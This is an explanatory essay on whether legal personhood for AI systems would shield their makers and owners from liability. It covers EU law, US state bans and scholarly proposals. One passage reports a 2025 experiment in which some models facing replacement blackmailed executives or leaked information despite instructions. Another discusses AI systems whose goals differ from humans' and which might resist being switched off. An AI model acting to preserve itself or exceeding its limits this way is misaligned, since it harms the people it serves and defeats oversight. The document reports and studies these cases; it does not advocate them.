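# Would granting AI systems legal personhood shield their creators and owners from liability?

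## Legal persons, liability and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal

Legal personhood would give an AI system rights and duties of its own, much as a company has. The system could own property, make contracts and be sued. It can do none of this now, so anyone it injures has to seek compensation from a human or a company. Critics, including Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in a 2017 article, fear that makers and owners would shift liability to an AI system with little or no money to pay victims. Proponents reply that personhood need not release anyone from liability and could give victims one more party to sue.

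Whether legal personhood would shield an AI system's makers and owners depends largely on the liability rules that a legislature attaches to the new status. Exclusive liability would shield them, because only the AI person would answer for the harm. Under concurrent liability, they would remain answerable alongside it. Liability here means a duty in civil law to pay for harm or for a broken obligation, and does not include criminal punishment.

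### Personhood and limited liability

A legal person is a human or an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The best-known such entity is the corporation. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observed in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that corporations can own property, sign contracts, take on debt, go to court and be convicted of crimes, though they have fewer rights than a human.

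Suppose a woman sets up a company with €50,000 to run delivery vans, which the company owns. If one of its drivers injures a pedestrian and a court awards €200,000, the company owes the money. If the company has no insurance and nothing beyond the original €50,000, the pedestrian does not receive the remaining €150,000, and the founder keeps her house and savings.

Limited liability protects the founder. Under this rule, a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts. The rule is separate from legal personhood, and the law can grant either without the other. A Scottish partnership and a French *société en nom collectif* are both legal persons distinct from their partners, yet the partners are personally liable for the firm's debts. An English limited partnership is not a legal person, but its limited partners risk only their contribution. A statute that made an AI system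 a legal person would therefore not release anybody from liability without a further rule. Legislatures have attached such a rule to most business companies, however, which is one reason critics expect AI personhood to come with limited liability.

Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own wrongs. If the founder drives a van carelessly and hits someone, she is personally liable. A court may also "pierce the veil", which means setting aside the company's separate personhood and holding its owners or controllers liable, typically because they used the company to evade a duty or treated its money as their own. Courts seldom do this, and the tests differ from country to country.

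### Who pays for harm by an AI system now

A maker or owner who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care is liable for negligence. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies said that people who use an AI system should take care to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. The victim normally has to prove both that someone failed to take care and that this failure caused the harm, which is hard when the system is opaque or has changed through learning.

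Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone who acts for you. An employer, for example, is liable for an employee's wrong at work, however careful the employer was. The doctrine doesn't fit AI systems well because it requires a wrong by another person, and an AI system is not a person in law. The Expert Group proposed, by analogy, that operators who use autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. Courts would judge the machine's performance by the human standard until machines do better than people, and then by the standard of comparable machines on the market.

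Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect. European law has worked this way since a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), resolves this by including software in its definition of a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems, treats the companies that provide them as manufacturers, and includes software that customers use through the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

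As of early December 2026, none of this applies yet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products.

Even then, the directive will not cover every harm. Only humans can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. Someone who loses savings through flawed investment software cannot recover them under the directive, as the European Law Institute points out in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The institute, an association of jurists, also expects difficulty in distinguishing software, which the directive covers, from genuine services, which it does not. It regards a defective companion chatbot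 as clearly a product, but the EU's Court of Justice has yet to settle the distinction. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a good deal for systems that go on learning after sale.

Article 15 of the directive prevents contracts and national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Article 13 prevents that liability from being reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. A member state that made AI systems legal persons could therefore hardly use their new status to release manufacturers from such claims. It might argue that a legal person is no longer a product, but the directive's definition of a product includes all software, which weakens that argument. The directive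 does not regulate the liability of owners and users as such, so a national law could shield them without conflicting with it.

### "Electronic persons" in the 2017 resolution

The European Parliament took up the question before any of these revisions. In a draft motion of 31 May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, suggested that robots' growing autonomy required rethinking everything from taxation to liability. Fortune covered the draft in *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016). The Parliament adopted the final version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. The resolution was not legally binding. Because the Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, it used the resolution to ask the European Commission, which can, for a proposal.

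Paragraph 59 listed options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last, 59(f), was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under it, the most advanced autonomous robots, if not others, would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that the status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

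The Parliament made the proposal because it feared a liability gap, in which an AI system does harm and existing law makes no one pay for it. It reasoned that existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from experience may behave in ways that none of them could foresee. The Parliament thought the 1985 directive would not fill the gap because it covered only manufacturing defects and left the victim to prove the defect and its link to the damage. It saw a similar problem in contract law with machines that choose their counterparties and negotiate terms.

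The revised directive partly addresses this concern. For the products it covers, courts will have to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. They will also have to presume a defect or causal link, subject to rebuttal, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

The Parliament was more cautious in the rest of the resolution than paragraph 59(f) alone suggests. It held in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". In paragraph 52 it said that, except in cases of property damage, future law should not limit a victim's compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The Parliament never settled whether an electronic person would pay instead of its maker and owner or alongside them, and the wording of 59(f) allows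 either. Only 59(c) expressly offered makers and owners limited liability, in return for payments into a compensation fund, and it did not require personhood.

### The open letter of 2018

Many readers took 59(f) to mean that the robot alone would be liable. The Irish Times article *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* described the plan as moving responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. In March 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter against the plan. She taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the French research centre CNRS. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June there were 257, according to Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2018). They included AI researchers, lawyers,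 ethicists, doctors and people from industry.

The signatories attacked the premise first. They denied that liability for self-learning robots would be impossible to prove, and put the Parliament's belief down to an inflated idea of what robots could do, fed by science fiction and press announcements. They then went through the legal models on which such a status might rest, which UP Magazine reproduced in *Is there any legal liability for robots?*:

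- On the model of a natural person, that is, a human, a robot would acquire rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the human rights that European law protects.
- On the model of a company, there would have to be humans behind the robot to represent and direct it, and the signatories held that a robot has none.
- On the model of a trust, an arrangement in which one person manages assets for another's benefit, the law would be very complex, would still need a human trustee in the last resort and would not solve the liability problem.

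Some of these objections are stronger than others. The human-rights objection opposes something the Parliament had not proposed, as Delvaux replied on 13 April 2018. Hansens's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports her saying that the Parliament had asked only for a study of the status, and that she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. The company objection describes how companies work now, and a legislature could require an AI person to have a human representative. Under a trust, a human would stay responsible in the last resort, which a victim would probably welcome and which is a drawback only to someone who wants a fully independent robot.

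The worry about a liability shield was more prominent in coverage of the letter than in the letter itself, which hardly mentions it. Gizmodo asked whether electronic personhood would absolve manufacturers and owners the way corporate personhood protects a company's owners. It also quoted Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, as saying that such personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

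### The Commission's expert group

In 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The half of the group that dealt with new technologies reported in November 2019 and concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personhood for purposes of liability. It argued that even when a system is fully autonomous, the law can generally attribute the risks behind any harm to existing persons, human or corporate. Where the law cannot do so, the group preferred new laws directed at those persons to a new category of person. The experts also mentioned ethical problems, but argued mainly that personhood would not be useful.

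The group said that if a legislature granted the status anyway, each electronic person would need assigned funds, because civil liability is paid out of assets and victims would gain nothing from suing a person without any. It would also need to be able to acquire assets of its own, which raises further questions about how it would enter into transactions. The assigned funds would in effect cap liability. Victims who hit the cap would then pursue the humans or companies behind the system, as they have long done with corporations. The group called this "piercing the electronic veil".

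The group's example is a fully autonomous car that is liable instead of its operator. Someone has to pay for the car's insurance or give it assets. If that money is less than victims would receive today, they have every reason to seek compensation from the person who benefits from the car. Otherwise, personhood has changed nothing of substance.

This argument is strong against exclusive liability but weaker against concurrent liability, where a victim could collect from the car's fund first and from the operator for the remainder. The example leaves out that arrangement. The experts also addressed only liability and took no position on company law, including whether an AI system could sit on a board.

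EU law has since developed as they wanted. In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personhood. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, members of the Parliament clashed over whether to bring it back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Their disagreement was about the duties of companies. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for their models like the makers of any other product, and one Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act was enough.

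### Sophia's citizenship

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia went further than any European body, at least in words, when it announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. No known decree or court ruling sets out the robot's rights or duties, and there is no documented evidence that anyone could sue it or that Hanson Robotics stopped being legally responsible for it. Citizenship is also an odd way to make a robot a legal person, since companies become legal persons by registration, without becoming citizens. Critics dismissed the announcement as publicity for the conference and the kingdom's technology plans, and said that Saudi women and migrant workers lacked freedoms that the robot appeared to have on stage.

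## The argument that personhood would shield makers and owners

Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Diamantis and Grant wrote their 2017 article in response to the European Parliament's resolution. Their argument about liability has four steps:

1. An AI system that is a legal person would owe compensation for the harm it does.
2. Its makers and owners would then no longer owe that compensation.
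3. The AI person would have too little money to pay, and punishment would not affect it.
4. Courts could not put this right afterwards by reaching the people behind the AI person.

### Legal persons that escaped account

The main precedent cited for this argument is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts and became insolvent after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors because their contracts were with the Council and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made the members pay.

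The United Nations had money but was hard to sue. In 1948 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring claims against states, and the court advised that it could. It took another half-century to confirm that the UN had to answer for its own breaches, and in 2017 there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

In a 1926 case, by contrast, a US-British tribunal did look behind the legal person. The Cayuga, a Native American people, had legal personhood in New York but not in international law, so the tribunal dealt with the individual members instead. But a treaty expressly required the arbitrators to apply principles of fairness, and the paper warns that judges without such an instruction may not be able to do the same.

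Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat whether to create a new legal person as a practical question about the law's purposes. They think the law should serve the material interests of the persons it recognises and enforce weighty moral rights, giving priority to those of humans when equally weighty rights conflict. They saw no widely accepted ground for moral rights in the robots of 2017, and argued that nobody has to build robots that would have them. They advised against personhood because they saw so little to weigh against the loss of accountability. Someone who gives more weight to the moral interests of AI systems could reject that advice and still accept the argument about liability.

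### Does personhood release makers and owners?

An AI person would owe compensation if its legal status included the duty to pay. A legislature could leave that duty out, since legal persons need not all have the same rights and duties. The authors think that giving AI systems rights without duties would make matters worse.

The claim that makers and owners would escape liability is the weakest part of the argument. A delivery driver is a legal person and is liable to the pedestrian he injures, but his employer is liable too. If the van's brakes were defective, the manufacturer is also liable. Personhood could widen an owner's liability by removing the obstacle to holding owners vicariously liable for what their AI systems do.

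Some relationships, unlike employment, do not usually make one party liable for the other's wrongs. Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. In common-law countries, parents are generally not liable for a child's wrongs merely because they are the parents. Shareholders do not owe their company's debts, and an AI person with an owner is rather like a company with a shareholder. A maker might also argue that the AI, as a separate person, made a free decision that broke the causal link between the maker's work and the harm. If a statute created AI persons without a rule on makers and owners, courts would have to choose among these comparisons.

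Supporters of this argument can reply that companies would press for statutes granting the form of personhood most favourable to them. They can also point out that no law expressly released the Tin Council's members from liability. British law gave the Council the legal capacities of a company without making its members liable, and the judges would not add a rule that did.

This reply is stronger for contracts than for injuries. The Council's members had promised its creditors nothing. Likewise, if an AI person made a contract in its own name, its owner would have promised the other party nothing. Today, by contrast, a trading algorithm's contract binds the person who uses the algorithm. But a maker's duty to design a safe product comes from the maker's own conduct, and does not disappear because someone else is also liable.

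Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, takes for granted that personhood would shield makers and owners, writing that a person harmed by an AI person could sue only the AI, as with corporations. This is too strong even for corporations, since people remain liable for their own wrongs.

The worry about money is well founded, and the Commission's expert group shared it. Even if the law required a starting fund, the money could run out. Courts can impose other sanctions, including prison, on a human who cannot pay. But in a 2018 blog post, Bryson argued that no penalty a court can impose would matter to an AI system, and that corporate personhood works only to the extent that the humans in control suffer when the company does wrong. Alexander and Caviola (2026), who study citizenship law and the social effects of AI, are less sure. They argue that an AI agent with goals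 needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might influence it, though they admit that nobody yet knows whether it would. Even if the threat worked, it would not compensate anyone who had already been harmed.

Victims also can't count on courts to pierce the veil, which the 2017 article, quoting two earlier scholars, likens to lightning. The article adds that an advanced robot might have nobody directing it after its launch, leaving no controller for a court to reach. But victims need to pierce the veil only if they have no direct claim against the maker or owner. The AI person's lack of assets and the courts' caution therefore hurt victims most when the AI person alone is liable.

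### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of doing $5 million of harm. The system is a legal person, and it owns only the $200,000 its maker has given it. The maker could remove the risk by spending $20,000 a year on a precaution.

Under exclusive liability, the victim collects $200,000 and loses the other $4.8 million. The maker can lose only the $200,000 it put in, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or $2,000 a year. If it had to pay for the whole harm, its expected loss would be $50,000. A $20,000 precaution is worth buying to avoid a loss of $50,000 but not to avoid one of $2,000, so a maker that considers only its own costs will skip it. The AI person would have to hold more than $2 million for the precaution to be worth buying.

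Under concurrent liability, the victim collects $200,000 from the AI person and $4.8 million from the maker. The maker also supplied the AI person's $200,000, so the maker's expected loss is still $50,000 and the precaution is still worth its cost.

This works only if the maker can pay. If the maker is a company with only $1 million besides the AI person's fund, the victim loses $3.8 million. The maker's expected loss is $12,000, so the precaution is again not worth its price to the maker. This can already happen without AI persons when a small company runs a large risk.

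*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) compares an AI person to a subsidiary. Brakel works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale AI risks. He expects firms to set up AI persons, let them take risks the firms would not take themselves, and allow them to fail. Firms can already use subsidiaries this way, so personhood would enlarge an existing problem. The size of the increase depends on whether the firm remains liable for its own part in building or running the system.

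### Chesterman's critique

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, doubts that AI personhood is needed at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he distinguishes instrumental reasons for personhood from inherent ones. The law treats companies as persons for an instrumental reason, because this is useful to others, and humans as persons for an inherent one, simply because they are human. He argues that advocates of AI personhood usually offer instrumental reasons but often rely on the unstated idea that machines are becoming like us.

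He finds most of their arguments both too simple and too complex. They are too simple because AI systems differ by degree and form no clear category to which the law could give legal personhood. If a particular system did need it, an existing legal form such as the company would be enough. The arguments are too complex because they depend on assumptions about future machines that would deserve personhood.

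On liability, Chesterman agrees with the 2017 article. He thinks people often overstate liability gaps, and that personhood would move responsibility away from those who bear it now. It would also give them a reason to shift risks to AI persons, so producers and users would probably benefit. He does not explain why a legislature could not keep them liable too. He notes that company law accepts a similar shift of risk to encourage investment. Kalantry doubts that AI developers need such encouragement, since they already have ample funding and innovate quickly, and expects that protection from liability would make them less careful.

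Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft chapter from January on superintelligence, keeps the same conclusion for present systems. Personhood, he writes, would "invert accountability": creators would escape blame, and the AI persons that took their place would lack assets and a conscience. He now goes into more detail about alternatives, asking for traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm. He also lists four policies that legislatures could adopt instead of full personhood:

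- statutes that reserve personhood for humans and their institutions
- criminal bans on building self-aware or self-replicating machines
- a limited status that lets AI systems act for humans but never in their own name
- an international charter to keep national rules from diverging.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in almost every field, matters to him because liability works only if a state can enforce it, and a system that could outwit the state might escape any sanction. He recommends "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", and would reconsider personhood for a system that showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. These conditions mostly concern what an AI system deserves. Even if a system met all of them, its maker could still be liable for a defect in its design.

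### State laws and bills in the United States

Alexander and Caviola count 12 US states that have had bills against AI personhood since 2022. By September 2026, four states had enacted one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood, in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. When Kalantry later asked for her reasons, Nichols also mentioned individual accountability. The statute, Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, but preserves it for companies. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for a similar list that includes weather and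 astronomical objects. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

The Idaho and Utah statutes contain no rule about who pays for harm, and Tennessee's statute only changes a definition. All three prevent an AI system from being the only party liable, because something that is not a person cannot owe damages. They do not add to the liability makers and owners already have.

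Some newer bills do assign liability. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes House Bill 469 as an attempt to end "the AI did it" as a legal defence. Under Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not be a person, marry, own property, manage a company or be liable for anything. The owner or user who directed or employed it would be responsible for any harm, even if someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, but not for mere misuse by others unless they had been negligent or the design was defective. The bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates or controls an AI system. A developer might therefore be liable as an owner even without a defect, which seems at odds with the separate rule for developers.

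The same bill protects parent companies. Courts could pierce the corporate veil and hold a parent liable for violations of the bill only if the claimant proved that someone had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that a corporate structure had served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled the AI system's development or use while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies. Another clause bars using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm by AI systems, but does not explain how this fits with the limits on piercing the veil.

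A 2025 Missouri bill contains nearly the same three grounds but uses them to give courts a power, whereas Ohio's version limits one. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary, *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a court could pierce the veil on any of these grounds if an AI system caused significant harm. In either state, a victim like the one in the example above could reach a parent company by proving that it had kept a subsidiary at $200,000 to avoid paying, though the motive would be difficult to prove. A second Missouri bill from 2025, summarised in the House's *Legal Personhood*, only denies personhood, in words close to Utah's.

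Neither Missouri bill has become law. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

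A California law that Kalantry describes bars defendants in civil cases from arguing, as a defence, that an AI system acted autonomously. The law does not address personhood, and the victim must still establish a claim.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a more detailed text for state legislatures to adopt. It would provide that an AI model is not a legal person for any purpose, and would rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or with intent.

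Its other provisions do more to stop personhood from shielding makers and owners. The most capable AI models would count as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid this only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full award from any of them. Contracts that made other firms cover a developer's liability would be void. The definition of a developer includes any company that controls one through day-to-day management of AI development, so a victim could sue such a parent without piercing the corporate veil. Passive investors would be exempt. If a state adopted these rules and later made AI systems legal persons, developers would still be liable as manufacturers.

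Under the bill, developers would have to pay for a harm only if the victim showed that the model was defective. Courts would consider whether humans could realistically have stopped the model, how the developer tested it and what safeguards were in place. If the developer had failed to keep the required records, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it.

The bill may also cover more than its sponsors advertise. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that the bill covers only models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, a very large amount. But under the bill itself, meeting that threshold is only one of two ways to qualify as a developer. The other is to develop, maintain or control a model that is general and dangerous enough, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

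### Do bans come too early?

Alexander and Caviola accept that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and that personhood could reduce human accountability if lawmakers designed it badly. But they object to ruling out every form of it now. Some scholars, including Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argue that letting advanced AI agents own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. A ban would stop judges from recognising even a narrow status that made AI systems liable without giving them political rights. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower prohibitions, such as one on AI voting, along with small trials of different kinds of legal status.

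Other critics of personhood, such as Hoel and Aguirre (2026) in *The Rights Monster*, fear that granting AI almost any rights, however narrow, would lead to broader ones. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be registered and controlled by humans, with decisions that are readable in court, so that nobody can use the systems as a shield against liability.

The objection that bans come too early has some merit for statutes like Idaho's, which prohibit all AI personhood and do nothing for victims. But waiting does little harm while no AI system needs the status, and a legislature can later repeal a ban. Withdrawing personhood from AI systems that already owned property and owed money would be harder, because someone would have to settle their debts and decide who got what was left.

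## Proposals for AI persons that keep humans liable

Some people who favour a legal status for AI systems don't want to release the humans behind them from liability. Some lawyers and philosophers propose such a status because they fear that victims of autonomous systems will otherwise have nobody to sue. Their proposals differ mainly in who would pay: an insurer, the AI system's user, or the AI system out of its own property.

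### Harm for which nobody is liable

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives an example of a possible liability gap. A household robot injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody can find out what went wrong. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or its software may have calculated that the home would be cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

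If the family sues for negligence, the makers can argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the injury. The Law Commission doubts that this would succeed, because English courts can treat even a very small risk as foreseeable, and the family need not show that anyone foresaw exactly how the harm would happen. The makers have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution. They then breached no duty of care, so nobody is liable in negligence.

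The Law Commission considers only negligence in this example. The family might also have a product liability claim, since a cleaning robot that injures children is probably defective. The liability gap is therefore narrower than the example suggests.

Its second example is harder for the victim. A healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnostic system. The company adapts another developer's general-purpose model, using data that a further firm helped prepare. The system then misdiagnoses a patient. The provider probably owed the patient a duty of care but may have used the system exactly as intended. It is unclear whether the other firms owed the patient any duty. To find out which of them caused the error, the patient would need expensive experts and technical details that the firms may protect as trade secrets. An AI person could help because the patient could sue it without first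 working out which firm was at fault.

The Law Commission says that autonomy can create liability gaps but doesn't always do so, and that the law already leaves some harm uncompensated when humans cause it. The paper lists three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality: it could fill the gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems themselves an incentive to be safe. The reasons it lists against are the danger of liability shields and the difficulty of arranging for AI systems to hold funds. But separating developers from liability is what critics mean by a shield, so the paper lists the same effect as both a benefit and a danger. A legislature that only wanted to fill gaps would have no reason to seek that effect.

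Personhood alone would also not have compensated the infant. A court would need a standard for judging the robot's conduct, and the Law Commission doubted that a reasonable human is the right comparison for a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The robot would also need money to pay damages. The Law Commission made no recommendation on personhood, and thought it unclear whether any AI system in mid-2025 was advanced enough for it.

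### Personhood as a bundle

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) rejects the common definition of a legal person as anything that has rights or duties. Animal welfare laws give animals rights without making them legal persons, and a law against cruelty to robots that feel pain would do the same for robots. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", such as owning property, making contracts, being liable and not being someone else's property. A legislature can grant some of these without the others. American slave states, for instance, held slaves criminally responsible while denying them most of the other incidents.

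Kurki divides the incidents into passive and active ones. Passive incidents protect their holder without requiring the holder to do anything, so even an infant has them. In his view, only beings that matter for their own sake can be purely passive legal persons. Active incidents depend on an ability to act, for example by making contracts or carrying out duties. An AI system could hold these without being conscious if its business partners could rely on it to adjust its behaviour to the contracts it had signed.

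Legal personhood can be treated as a bundle of rights, powers and duties that the law can grant or impose separately. Liability concerns what an entity does rather than the protections it is owed, so a legislature could make an AI system liable without deciding whether it has moral worth. To pay damages, the system would also need the power to own property. Releasing its maker from liability would be a separate decision, because it would change the maker's legal position without adding to the system's own rights, powers or duties.

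Kurki gives most attention to AI systems as commercial actors. He asks how far such a system's assets and debts are separate from its owner's, and how freely it can use its legal powers. He finds the question lawyers usually ask, whether the system is a tool, a representative or a legal person, too crude. Separate assets and freedom to use legal powers can exist without each other. A teenager, for example, may own money that her father's creditors cannot touch, although her father can still control how she spends it.

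The shield depends on separateness, which Kurki divides into three levels:

- **Unity.** The AI system has no assets of its own, and its owner owes whatever it agrees to. Banks' trading software works this way, even though most trades happen without human involvement.
- **Partial separation.** The AI system runs a fund or company that belongs to its owner. The owner has limited liability, but the owner's creditors can reach the company if the owner goes bankrupt.
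- **Total separation.** Neither side's creditors can reach the other's assets, and the owner cannot end the arrangement.

A law can give an AI system more freedom to act without separating its liabilities from its owner's. For example, a statute could let the system make contracts without anyone's approval and still require its owner to honour them all.

### An AI trustee with insurance

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered an AI system's ability to pay long before such systems were practical. He imagined a program that gradually takes over the work of a trustee. At first it helps a human trustee with investments and payments. Later, people who set up trusts require the human to follow its investment advice because it does better than humans. Eventually someone leaves out the human altogether, perhaps to save the fee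 or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss. Solum considers the objection that a program with no assets could not do so, and replies that the program might buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. The insurer would then compensate the beneficiaries.

Solum's proposal would replace a human trustee, who would owe losses personally, with an insured AI. Solum points out that the manufacturer of a malfunctioning system may already be liable for a defective product, and nothing in his proposal would end that liability. But beneficiaries would be as well protected as before only if the insurance policy paid at least as much as the human trustee could have.

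Solum accepts that insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. But he argues that his trustee program could not steal, so there would be nothing to deter. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a more sophisticated system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information obtained from other AI systems.

That exception has become important. The Law Commission describes a 2025 experiment in which a leading AI developer gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information at fictional companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goals, some blackmailed executives or leaked information to competitors, even after being told not to. Beneficiaries of a trust run by such a model would need protection against deliberate wrongs, and Solum thought such cover might be unavailable.

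### Users who pay for their AI agents

Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in a 2011 book that the law could treat an AI system as the legal agent of the person or company using it. A legal agent acts for someone else, the principal, and the contracts it makes within its authority bind the principal. In *the law of artificial agents*, Chopra describes the book's aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". In a separate paper, Chopra and White concluded that the law could explain contracts made by software without treating AI systems as persons.

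If AI systems were agents without being legal persons, their users would be liable, but not in every case. If a bank's trading software were its agent instead of its tool, the bank might be able to refuse a contract that went beyond the software's authority. The other party could ordinarily sue an agent who had exceeded its authority, but it could not sue software that is not a legal person, so it could be left with the loss. Kurki notes that the software would need property of its own to be liable in such a case.

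Chopra and White also distinguish dependent legal persons, who need someone else to exercise their legal powers, from independent ones, who can act for themselves. They give companies, children and people without mental capacity as examples of persons who may have to act through others. Chopra (2013), in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, suggests that the law might first recognise AI persons for convenience, and leave independent personality until they have more sophisticated abilities.

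A statute that made every AI person dependent on a human guardian would keep a human in control, but it would also have to specify whether the guardian was liable for the AI person's debts.

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner would make the user liable. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, he rejects full personhood for software and argues that its legal status should fit its role. He proposes a limited status for software that makes its own decisions, so that the law could recognise a wrong by the software and attribute it to the human or company using it. This would remove the obstacle to vicarious liability. A victim would have to show that the software's conduct was wrongful, but not that its user had been careless. The software would not need any money, because the user would pay.

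German law already has a concept for such a status, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* (partial legal capacity), which gives an entity only the capacities its function requires. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) recommends it as a way to close responsibility gaps without treating machines as humans. If AI systems were full legal persons, lawmakers would have to explain why the systems lacked constitutional rights and workers' protections.

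Teubner's rule would suit the diagnostic system because its user is a healthcare provider that can insure itself. It would help the infant injured by the household robot less, since the robot's user is probably the infant's family. In that case the maker would have to remain liable too.

Teubner does not apply the rule to every case. He also considers humans and software that work together so closely that they form an association, and systems that interact with many others (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). For networks of interacting systems, he proposes a risk pool, which could pay compensation when a court cannot identify one system's wrongful act.

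The European Commission's expert group wanted much the same result without giving AI systems a new legal status. If a legislature is willing to enact a rule to that effect, partial legal capacity adds little for victims.

### AI systems with property of their own

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would give AI systems more rights than Teubner would, and for a different reason. In their article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they consider future systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that humans do not share. If the law treats these systems as mere property, humans can switch them off or change their goals at will. They argue that this would put humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

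Salib and Goldstein propose to change these incentives through trade. If an AI system could make enforceable contracts, both it and humans would have something to gain from dealing with each other repeatedly. It would also need property, because contracts would be of little use to a system that could not keep its earnings. The right to bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful harm, would let it protect what it had. They think that a right merely to be spared needless harm would do little for human safety.

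These rights would make an AI system worth suing, since it would have assets to pay damages with. The argument for them does not require releasing the system's developer, who could remain liable for negligence or a defect. The AI person would then be an additional defendant.

If an owner could take the system's earnings at any time, the system would have little reason to trade peacefully. The proposal therefore works best with something close to Kurki's total separation, in which nobody owns the system. Victims would then have the AI person to sue in place of an owner.

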